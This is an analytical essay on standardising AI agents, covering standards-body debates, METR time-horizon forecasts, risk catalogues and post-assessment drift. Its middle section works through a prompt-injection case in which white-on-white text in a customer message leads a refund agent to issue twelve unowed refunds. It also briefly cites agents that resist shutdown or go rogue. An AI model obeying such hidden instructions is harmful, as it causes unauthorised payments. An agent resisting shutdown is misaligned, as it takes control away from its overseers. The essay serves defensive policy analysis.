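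TCP/IP developed in a much smaller community of defence contractors. The US government paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, and from 1 January 1983 contractors had to use it to stay connected to ARPANET, the military research network. Anyone could implement it for free, while companies wanting to use OSI had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO. In 1989, Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP had become the de facto standard, through use rather than a formal vote.

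OSI lost to TCP/IP despite wide official support. Almost every government outside the US actively opposed the internet protocols, and most favoured OSI, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) credits TCP/IP's victory to the US government's adoption and purchasing power. But in 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy computers that used OSI, so official purchasing supported both. The public money that produced free, working software was probably more important. In a 2013 post to an internet history mailing list, Noel Chiappa called Russell's account largely accurate but thought it focused too much on committees. TCP/IP already had more users, and a network is more useful when more people are on it.

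OSI's openness gave incumbents a way to delay it, which counts against the claim that open, deliberate procedures prevent capture. The same history better supports the worry about settling on a design too early. The designers of TCP/IP did not anticipate how large the internet would become, and it began to run into limits on routing and addressing. The internet community defined IPv6 to replace the addressing system in 1996, but IEEE Spectrum put its share of global traffic at only about 1% in 2013.

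The story also shows that a late standard can lose, though the winner need not be a large company's own design. TCP/IP was free and publicly funded. Its early speed probably owed a lot to a small group of engineers who had little money at stake. The IETF, which took over its development, slowed down once commercial interests arrived. Companies already have commercial interests in AI agents, so a new committee would start in conditions closer to the IETF's in the late 1990s than to those of the defence contractors.

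People who work on agents, including the chair of Study Group 17, often make this comparison. *Challenging the status quo of AI security* (Digital Watch, 2025) reports that the security specialist Sounil Yu proposed an "OSI model for AI" at a public panel in July 2025. The comparison works best for interoperability, where agents from different companies have to exchange messages. Each company gains when more agents can connect to its own, just as each computer owner gained from a larger network.

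It works much less well for safety. If two computers can't exchange a file, both owners notice and can choose a different protocol. But two agents could exchange messages perfectly and still make a payment that neither owner wanted, or harm someone who never agreed to use them. Roberts and Ziosi argue that, for AI standards in general, companies have good reasons to cooperate on connections but weaker reasons to develop strict rules against harms to other people. Widespread use of an agent protocol would therefore show that it is convenient, but would be weak evidence that it is safe. ITU also accepts that the OSI metaphor works only "to a certain degree", because agents need a way for people to set objectives and stop them.

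### Standardise agents now or later?

Yu's panel followed a Study Group 17 workshop on AI security held the same morning. One session dealt with agent identity, meaning how to tell who an agent is, whom it acts for and what it may do. Participants disagreed about whether to start standardising immediately or wait for industry to converge. According to ITU, some wanted many kinds of stakeholders to agree on requirements through a formal process, while others preferred a modular approach that would let several designs develop at the same time.

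They agreed more on the requirements themselves. The session concluded that an agent's permissions should be limited in scope, traceable and revocable, and that standards bodies should support early coordination, for example through shared requirements or best practices.

The panel's speakers urged immediate action. Babak Hodjat of Cognizant, an IT services company with 350,000 employees, said that its divisions were already bringing in their own agents and needed to connect them. But Debora Comparin, who spoke about identity, began by asking what an agent's identity is. A committee would struggle to standardise something its experts can't yet define. Comparin now co-chairs the ITU group announced in July 2026, whose planned work begins with common terms and definitions. The chair of Study Group 17 has said both that this is a good time to standardise and that the ITU is "deliberately taking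 the time to get the foundations right". These statements are consistent if the work can start now and still take a long time.

The IETF had a similar debate in Vienna on 23 July 2026, when it considered whether to form a working group on agent communication. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record several non-binding shows of hands. Participants thought the need for interoperability was clear, by 155 to 30, and supported forming a group, by 154 to 51, but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. Although 137 people were willing to write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the protocols, while 28 said they would not and 40 expressed no opinion.

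One participant, Grace Rachmany, suggested that what others called fragmentation could also be early experimentation. Another, Stephen Farrell, worried that nobody had shown how agents could safely pass complicated authorisation information to one another. He suggested waiting for others to produce a proof of concept before deciding which gaps to fill.

Several kinds of evidence would favour starting work on a standard now. Accidents or fraud might show that agents cause harm because companies have no common way to check identities and permissions. Customers might find it increasingly expensive to leave one company's system for another. Or separate teams might build agents to the same draft and find that the agents work together, which would suggest the design is mature enough to standardise.

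The case for waiting would be stronger if the leading specifications kept changing in ways that broke earlier versions, or if experts still couldn't agree on what an agent is. There were signs of both in Vienna. Several participants found the term "agent" unclear. One noted that the next version of a widely used protocol for connecting models to tools would remove its built-in sessions, while the proposed group wanted to create a new session layer. Others replied that the two layers were separate.

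On this evidence, it seems too early to settle on a complete protocol for agents, but a good time to agree on general requirements. For example, a rule that users must be able to withdraw an agent's permissions would probably survive several changes of technology, though it may be difficult to meet. Pamela Dingle pointed out in Vienna that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available.

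## How much do AI agents change during one drafting cycle?

A committee that starts writing a standard for agents today has to guess what they will be able to do when it is published. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of agents' progress. On its latest figures, the length of task that the best agents can complete doubles in less than four months. At that rate, it would grow about 1,000-fold over a 36-month ISO project. This number is much less certain than it looks, and it matters for only some parts of a standard.

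### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed this measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world.

METR first has to find out how long each task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without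 reliable times, it uses estimates.

Each agent attempts every task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/β). If β were 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about four hours.

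The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

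### The newest figures

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196.5 days (about six and a half months) over the period since 2019, but 130.8 days (just over four months) for models released since 2023.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, that is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, or roughly four doublings in 15 months. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, but the growth between them fits the reported rate well.

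### Growth over a drafting cycle

If the horizon doubles every d months, then over a cycle of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

The table applies this formula to ISO's three tracks. A seven-month doubling time is slightly slower than METR's trend since 2019, and a four-month doubling time is close to its trend since 2023.

| Doubling time | 18-month track | 24-month track | 36-month track |
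|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6-fold | 11-fold | 35-fold |
| 4 months | 23-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 3.6 months | 32-fold | 102-fold | 1,024-fold |

If agents start at tasks that take a person one work week, 35-fold growth would bring them to tasks that take about eight months, and 1,024-fold growth to tasks that take about 20 years.

The growth over a whole cycle overstates how out of date a new standard is, because the experts can keep changing the text until the content freeze. On the 36-month track, the freeze comes about a year before publication. In that year, the horizon would grow about threefold at the slowest rate in the table and tenfold at the fastest. Growth then continues for as long as the standard stays in force. In the slow case, a text can last nine years. A four-month doubling time would multiply the horizon by 134 million over that period, which is not a believable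 forecast.

### Why the forecast is uncertain

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a fixed period, so small errors in the doubling time become large errors in projected growth. Changing the tasks in METR's January update shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165.3 days to 130.8. Over 36 months, the first figure implies growth of about 100 times and the second about 330 times, for the same AI systems.

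Long tasks are also hard to time. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

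That is fairly reassuring about the trend, but a doubling time 10% longer or shorter than four months would still change the 36-month increase to about 290-fold or 1,024-fold. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. For the AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend since 2019 probably includes some of this easier range, so it may not predict later growth well.

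Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each unit always represents the same increase. An agent with a horizon 1,000 times longer is therefore not 1,000 times more capable, and certainly not 1,000 times more dangerous.

### What the horizon leaves out

A 50% success rate is far too low for most work that a standard would cover. Few companies would let an agent issue refunds if it got half of them wrong. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend from a lower starting point, but says it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

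The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a result that software can check, and they don't require an agent to deal with other people or know a project's history. The November update added more open-ended work, on which models performed worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

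Workplace data also suggest that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI agents can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had to convert scores from another index into time horizons, which may account for part of the gap. But even a much smaller gap would matter to a committee deciding which risks are urgent.

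If agents' ability at work stayed a constant 33-fold behind their benchmark results, it would lag by about 18 months at the newest doubling time. That would give the committee extra time equal to half of a 36-month drafting cycle. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

Even when people use capable systems, the benefits are hard to predict. In early 2025, METR found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but its new data were only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

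### The rate can change too

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but recent evidence suggests that progress can speed up within a single cycle. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

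The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

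Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but it is much less clear how large it is and how far it extends to the rest of the industry.

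If a change of this size came halfway through a 36-month project, cutting the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to three and a half, the time horizon would grow about 210-fold over the project instead of 35-fold. Nobody could have known this when the committee set its schedule. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic's index and the time horizon are different scales.

It is also unclear whether the rate will rise or fall next. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the acceleration could compound as AI does more of the research. However, Cotra also says that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep up the new pace.

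### Does a more capable agent make a standard obsolete?

Even if the fastest figures are right and horizons grow 1,000-fold while a committee works, the standard wouldn't necessarily be obsolete. A clause becomes outdated when something it depends on changes, and some clauses depend very little on what an agent can do.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, includes a control under which an organisation defines and assigns roles and responsibilities for AI. This control is as relevant to an agent that can do a week's work as to one that can do an hour's, and probably more so, because someone is accountable for more work. Another control covers event logs, which should run at least while the system is in use. It should also remain useful as agents improve, although a week of an agent's work might produce a log that nobody has time to read.

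Test methods become outdated much faster. ISO/IEC TS 4213, written for classifiers, is already of little use for agents, and a test designed for agents could reach its limit even sooner. METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, and by 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR can replace its tasks at any time, but replacing tasks written into a standard would require an amendment and a ballot.

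Numerical thresholds have a similar problem. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). But Cotra describes capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match an older one trained with 10^25 and still fall below the threshold. The Act seems to allow for this, since it lets the European Commission change the number.

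A list of threats usually becomes outdated because it lacks newer attacks. Work on ISO/IEC 27090, the guide to attacks on AI systems, began in 2022, the year people started using the term "prompt injection". A list fixed at the start of that year would have omitted prompt injection, now one of the main attacks on agents. Its entry on data poisoning would still be useful, though, because attackers continue to use that method.

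Controls that name a particular safeguard can fail less visibly. NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests filters that stop a system from producing harmful or illegal content. Such a filter may work perfectly and still miss an agent that makes an unwanted payment without writing anything objectionable. A rule could also protect people less as agents take on longer tasks, even if its wording stayed the same. Suppose a person must approve each task before an agent starts it. If the typical task grows from one that would take a person 15 minutes to one that would take 40 hours, each approval covers 160 times as much work, and the person approving it knows far less about what will happen.

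An agent can also change in ways that matter without a change in its time horizon. If a company gives an existing agent access to a payment system, the agent needs different controls, but its measured horizon may stay the same.

METR's growth figures therefore matter mainly for the technical parts of a standard, which specify a test, a number, a list of attacks or a particular safeguard. At the latest doubling time, horizons would grow about tenfold between the content freeze and publication on the 36-month track. A committee could check whether each technical clause would still work for an agent that can take on ten weeks of work instead of one.

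## Do existing risk catalogues cover autonomy and tool use?

Existing risk catalogues, which list and classify AI risks or threats and usually suggest responses, only partly cover autonomy and tool use. The best-known ones deal with security testing, human oversight and recovery from incidents, all of which matter for agents. But they mostly leave each company to decide what an agent may do with its tools, how much it may do before someone checks, and how to undo the results.

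NIST, ISO and IEC published the four main documents between January 2023 and July 2024, before several of the best-known agents went on sale. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates Anthropic's Computer Use to October 2024 and OpenAI's Operator to January 2025. Both products operate other software through its ordinary screens and buttons.

### A refund that goes wrong

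Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' messages. The agent can search order records, issue refunds through the payment system and send emails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these among the usual actions of customer-service agents. The shop's only limit is that an employee must approve any refund above $100.

A customer writes to complain about a broken kettle that cost $75. The message also contains a line, in white text on a white background, claiming that a supervisor has approved refunds for everything the customer bought this year. The customer has made 12 purchases of $75 each. The agent looks them up, issues 12 refunds and emails a confirmation. The shop has paid out $900 when it owed at most $75. Each refund was below the limit, so no employee saw any of them.

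This is a prompt injection. An injection is direct if the attacker sends the text to the agent, as here, and indirect if the attacker hides it somewhere the agent will look later, such as a delivery note in the order records. Zhang and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison, who identifies three conditions that together make agents hard to secure: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The refund agent meets all three and would be of little use to the shop otherwise.

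Such attacks often work in tests. In the InjecAgent benchmark, an agent built on GPT-4 was vulnerable in 24% of cases, and in about 47% when the attackers reinforced their instructions. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates may not apply to current models. But more capable models aren't necessarily safer. On another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between a model's capability and its vulnerability to indirect injection, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows hidden ones. They add that more capable models often do better on standard safety tests, so the relationship doesn't hold for every measure of safety.

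### What the four documents list

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility. Under Map, it describes a system's purpose, setting and possible effects. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system, and under Manage, it decides which risks to treat and prepares for incidents. Each function has subcategories that describe results, such as having a process for human oversight, and organisations can choose the ones they find useful. NIST doesn't set a level of acceptable risk.

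The supplement on generative AI, NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), is the closest of the four to an ordinary catalogue. It describes twelve risks and suggests actions for each part of the framework it covers. ISO/IEC 23894, the risk guidance, has an annex of risk sources, meaning features of a system or its surroundings that can create risk. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, lists controls. A company seeking certification must explain which controls it has left out, and it can add its own.

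| Document | What it mainly assesses | What it lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | An AI system and the organisation responsible for it | Four functions, with 19 categories and 72 subcategories |
| Generative AI Profile | A generative model or application, and especially its output | Twelve risks: weapons information; confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenisation; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; value chain and components |
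| ISO/IEC 23894 | An organisation's handling of risks from its AI systems | Seven risk sources: complex environments; lack of transparency and explainability; level of automation; machine learning; hardware; life-cycle problems; technology readiness |
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | An organisation | 38 controls in nine areas: policies; internal organisation; resources; impact assessment; life cycle; data; information for interested parties; use of AI systems; third parties and customers |

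About half of the profile's risks concern what a model writes or draws, partly because of what NIST chose to cover. Its working group concentrated on governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracing where a piece of text or an image came from). NIST also limited the list to risks for which there was already evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That is reasonable for a document that organisations will use immediately, but it means that NIST can add a new kind of risk only after the evidence exists.

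### Which entries apply to the refund?

The profile directly addresses prompt injection, which is how the failure starts. Its information security section describes direct and indirect forms of the attack and warns of consequences for connected systems. It notes that researchers had already used indirect injection to steal private data and run malicious code on other people's machines. Among other actions, it suggests red teaming against prompt injection. A shop that followed this advice might well have found the white-text trick before any customer did.

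However, red teaming finds only the attacks that someone thinks to try. The shop also needs to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, and the documents are much less specific about how to do that.

**Permissions.** Under the AI RMF, the shop should specify the scope of the agent's use and identify controls for its components, including those from other companies. Under the profile, it should also document the effects of third-party plugins, which connect a model to outside services. The profile notes that access control over plugins is often inconsistent or insufficient, but it does so in a passage about reporting incidents and doesn't go on to recommend restricting what a plugin can do.

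ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on using a system as intended, but it would do little to prevent the loss, because the agent was intended to issue refunds. NIST does refer readers of the AI RMF to its cybersecurity guidance, which covers access control for computer systems in general. A security engineer would probably know to apply that guidance, but a manager working only from the AI documents might not.

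Where a limit is enforced also matters. If the shop writes "never refund more than the customer is owed" into the agent's instructions, hidden text may override it, but hidden text has no effect on a payment system's check of each refund against a list of approved returns. Nannini and colleagues therefore treat restricting privileges outside the model as a compliance problem specific to agents. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that this works. They report that Progent, a research system for controlling an agent's privileges, can bring the success rate of attacks close to zero, though its design assumes that agents behave more predictably than they do.

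**Chains of actions.** The AI RMF has an entry on documenting how people will use and oversee a system's output. This suits a model that scores loan applications, because a bank employee can look at the score before anyone lends money. The refund agent's output is the payment itself, so anyone who reviews the output does so after the money has been sent. Another entry covers defining the task that a system supports, with classifiers, generative models and recommenders as examples.

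The shop would also have to estimate the likelihood and size of each impact it identifies. Since the agent can't refund more than $100 without approval, the shop might put the worst case at $100. The agent actually paid out nine times that, because it acted 12 times. The shop is free to consider the total under the AI RMF, but no entry prompts it to. ISO/IEC 23894 lists "level of automation" as a risk source, which should at least lead the shop to ask whether an employee ought to approve refunds, but the shop had already asked that when it settled on its $100 threshold.

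Suppose the shop delegates refunds to a second agent. The first agent reads messages and requests refunds, and the second issues them. The second agent never receives the white text, only a normal-looking request from an agent it has no reason to doubt.

NIST recognises in the AI RMF that risks can come from a system's interactions with other AI systems. But it also suggests that a system may need less attention at first if it interacts only with other computer systems and wasn't trained on sensitive data. The payment agent could fit that description, even though it moves the money. NIST adds that such systems still need regular assessment because they can affect people indirectly.

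ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on dividing responsibilities among an organisation, its partners, its suppliers and its customers. This would help if the payment agent belonged to another company, but it wouldn't help the agent tell a genuine request from a false one. According to Zhang and colleagues, existing liability rules don't settle who is responsible when an agent delegates a task through a chain of tools and causes harm.

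The documents give more guidance on reversing a problem once someone notices it. The AI RMF covers ways to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, along with plans for incident response and recovery. Under the profile, the shop would set criteria for deactivation in advance and verify that the system can recover from errors and repair them. The profile's definition of an AI incident includes harm to property, so the lost money would count.

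Deactivating the agent would prevent a thirteenth refund, but it wouldn't recover the $825 that the shop didn't owe. NIST's AI RMF defines resilience as a system's return to normal function after something unexpected. The agent could be working normally again within minutes while the money stayed in the customer's account. The shop would need the customer or the bank to cooperate to get it back. It could have prepared for this by holding refunds for a day.

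None of the four documents requires a company to separate actions it can undo from actions it can't. The distinction matters less for a chatbot, whose owner can sometimes remove harmful content after it appears. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent may transfer money before anyone reviews its work.

### Do the documents mention agents at all?

Zhang and colleagues claim that the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and current frontier safety policies contain no references to "agent", "agentic" or autonomous AI systems.

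NIST's AI RMF does not use the words "agent" or "agentic", but it discusses autonomy. Its definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy". An appendix states that AI systems can make decisions autonomously and describes arrangements between people and AI that range from "fully autonomous to fully manual". The appendix also lists the division of roles between people and AI as an issue for further research.

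The Generative AI Profile isn't on Zhang and colleagues' list, but it does mention AI agents in one suggested action. There, NIST lists "autonomous agents" among security threats, between reverse engineering and model theft. Elsewhere in the profile, "agents" refers to chemical and biological agents. The suggested action covers agents that might attack a company's system, but not the company's own agent, which might make a mistake or be tricked.

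The claim about the AI Act has a similar problem. Nannini and colleagues confirm that the Act does not define an agent, but its definition of an AI system refers to varying levels of autonomy.

ISO and IEC defined "AI agent" before any of the four documents came out. Their vocabulary standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), has a clause headed "Agent". It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. Two outside groups reproduce this definition: oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, in *Agentic AI*, and FAME in *Artificial intelligence agent (AI agent)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving. ISO/IEC 42001 relies on this vocabulary for its terms, so a company using that standard already has an official definition of "AI agent",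 whether or not the controls use the term.

The definition covers the refund agent, but it could also cover a thermostat because it doesn't mention planning, tools or human approval. oneM2M supplements it with a description of systems that use large models to break a complex problem into manageable steps. The committees had a term for agents, but it was too broad to help a company decide which systems need extra controls.

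NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a notice on the online edition, but the update may not add much on autonomy and tool use. The notice refers to a White House instruction of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and none of those changes concerns agents.

### What agent-specific catalogues add

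OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The table shows how each of the ten entries applies to the shop.

| OWASP entry | What it could look like in the shop |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text changes the agent's task from answering a complaint to refunding every order |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses the refund tool, which it has permission to use, for refunds the shop doesn't owe |
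| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent handles a customer's request with a supervisor's access rights |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An order-search tool from another company contains hidden instructions |
| Unexpected code execution | An attachment leads the agent to run a program on the shop's server |
| Memory and context poisoning | The agent stores the false approval and applies it to later messages |
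| Insecure inter-agent communication | The payment agent can't verify who sent a refund request |
| Cascading failures | The false approval leads to wrong refunds, then to wrong stock records and accounts |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a large refund because the agent's explanation is convincing |
| Rogue agents | The agent goes on issuing refunds outside its instructions after the attack has ended |

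The white-text attack falls under the first two entries, and the two-agent version also falls under the entry on communication between agents. The list shows which part of the shop's system needs work much more clearly than the profile's single heading for information security does. It is less helpful after the money has gone, because it has no separate entry for reversal. It also covers only security risks, so it helps less if the agent simply misreads the returns policy.

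More than 100 security researchers and practitioners contributed to OWASP's list. OWASP can publish faster than ISO because it doesn't need a ballot of national bodies, but this also means nobody has to balance the interests of shops, customers and software companies in the final text. Nannini and colleagues note that the list arrived after the drafting cycle for Europe's AI cybersecurity standard, whose working documents didn't yet reflect it.

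In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, published an agentic profile that keeps the four functions of NIST's AI RMF and adds guidance for agents under each. A company that already uses the framework can therefore extend its work instead of starting again with a separate list. Besides outside attacks, the profile covers agents that pursue unintended goals, gain access rights without authorisation or resist being shut down.

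Researchers wrote the Berkeley profile, so it has neither NIST's official standing nor a standards committee's approval. The profile and OWASP's list are both voluntary unless a customer writes them into a contract.

### Are general duties enough?

One view is that general duties already cover agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act's legislators chose to regulate AI systems by their function so that they wouldn't have to update the definition as designs changed. An agent meets every part of that definition. NIST similarly wanted the AI RMF to apply to any AI technology and to describe outcomes without prescribing methods.

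This is an advantage when a revision takes years. NIST's entry on human oversight applied to refund agents from the day they went on sale, without an amendment or a vote. A careful company that worked through the AI RMF would probably find most of the weaknesses in the shop's design.

A less careful company could satisfy the same entries and still be exposed to losses. One shop might limit the total its agent can refund in a day, while another might have an employee read the agent's log every Friday. Both have a documented process for human oversight, but the second could pay out several days of improper refunds before anyone noticed.

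The AI Act's requirements for risk management and human oversight of high-risk systems may not apply to a shop's customer-service agent, even if it can pay out money. According to Nannini and colleagues, an ordinary customer-service agent is subject to data protection law and the Act's transparency rules, plus the rules for online platforms if it works on one. It counts as high-risk only if it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions, whereas an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk from the start.

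Others would keep the existing documents but add entries for agents, as the Berkeley profile does. Zhang and colleagues argue that NIST, ISO and the EU did not design their frameworks for systems that choose tools as they go, keep memories that an attacker can alter, or pass tasks to one another. They recommend measures specific enough to write into a standard. They say a company should treat retrieved text as untrusted, check each use of a tool against what the agent is authorized to do, keep records that investigators can use, and ask a person to confirm actions with lasting effects, such as financial transactions.

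With these measures, the shop would probably have kept its money. The check on authority is the most reliable of them, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Human confirmation might fail if an employee had to approve 12 small refunds one at a time on a busy afternoon.

More specific entries would also need revising more often. Still, the two views differ less than they first appear to, because Nannini and colleagues defend the Act's neutral definition but also think that agents' particular risks need dedicated analysis in practice. They cite The Future Society, a think tank, which concluded that the European technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

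A third group of critics wants assessors to examine sequences of actions as well as organisations, systems and outputs, because the harm comes from a combination of actions that may each be acceptable on their own. For example, an auditor who examined any one of the shop's 12 refunds would find a real order, a valid payment and an amount below the limit.

Zhang and colleagues give technical reasons for this view. They describe plans in which errors build up from step to step, and protections that work for one tool but give little assurance once several tools and agents interact. An agent may also take different steps when given the same request twice, so a safe result in one test may not be repeated in the next.

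An agent with ten possible actions at each of 12 steps could follow a trillion (10^12) different sequences, too many for any laboratory to test. Defenders of the older documents can also reply that a "system" already includes everything it does over time, so an assessor who looks only at single actions has applied the AI RMF badly.

That reply is fair for an assessment of the whole system, but less so for the individual controls. The attacker exploited the fact that the shop's $100 threshold applied to each refund separately. The shop could have limited total refunds to $100 per customer per day without testing any sequences. The payment system would then have allowed the $75 for the kettle and blocked the second refund, which would have brought the total to $150. An attacker with 12 customer accounts could get around this limit, so the shop would also need a limit on the agent's total refunds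 across all customers.

A standards committee could require limits like these without naming any product or type of model. It could start from the inventory that Nannini and colleagues consider an agent provider's most basic task. This inventory covers the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The shop would list only three external actions, which are searching orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. For each one, it could record how often the agent may do it, the largest total it may reach, and whether anyone can reverse it.

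## What happens when an agent changes after it has been assessed?

An inventory of an agent's actions and limits is accurate when a company writes it, but six months later the agent may run on a newer model, use more tools and remember thousands of customers. Under EU law, some changes to a high-risk system require a new assessment. Lawmakers took this rule from product law, where most changes are separate, visible events. The rule works reasonably well when a company installs a new model, but badly when an agent's behaviour shifts a little every day.

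### Why an assessment needs a fixed object

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The evidence is tests and documents about a particular version of a system, used for a particular purpose. It is useful to a buyer only if the product they receive is the same as the one the company tested, or differs in ways that don't matter.

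It is easy to check whether a kettle's design has changed since it was assessed, because a new design usually has a new model number. The EU regulates products from toys to pressure vessels under a common system, the New Legislative Framework, which includes the AI Act. According to Nannini and colleagues, the framework's official handbook, the Blue Guide, sets three conditions for treating updated software as a new product. The update must change the product's functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment didn't anticipate. It must also change the hazard or increase the risk, and someone must then supply the modified product or put it into service.

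The handbook was written with firmware updates and patches in mind. An agent that builds up a memory changes without a dated update, and nobody supplies it a second time. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

### Five kinds of change

The table lists five ways an agent can change after its assessment. The "provider" is the company that develops the agent and sells it under its own name, and the "customer" is the organisation that uses it.

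| Change | Who makes it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The company that supplies the underlying model | A version number, if the supplier publishes one |
| New tools | The provider or the customer | A change in the agent's settings, though another company's tool can change without a new name |
| Accumulated memory | The agent, using what it reads and does | Saved notes, often without a history of earlier versions |
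| Edits to instructions or code | The agent, if it has permission to change those files | A file history, if someone has set one up |
| Retraining of parameters | The provider, the customer or an automatic process | A new model file, though continuous training may overwrite the old one |

Self-modification means that a system changes its own instructions, memory, code, tools or parameters. Behavioural drift is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that happens without a new assessment, whatever the cause. A supplier's model update can therefore cause drift without self-modification.

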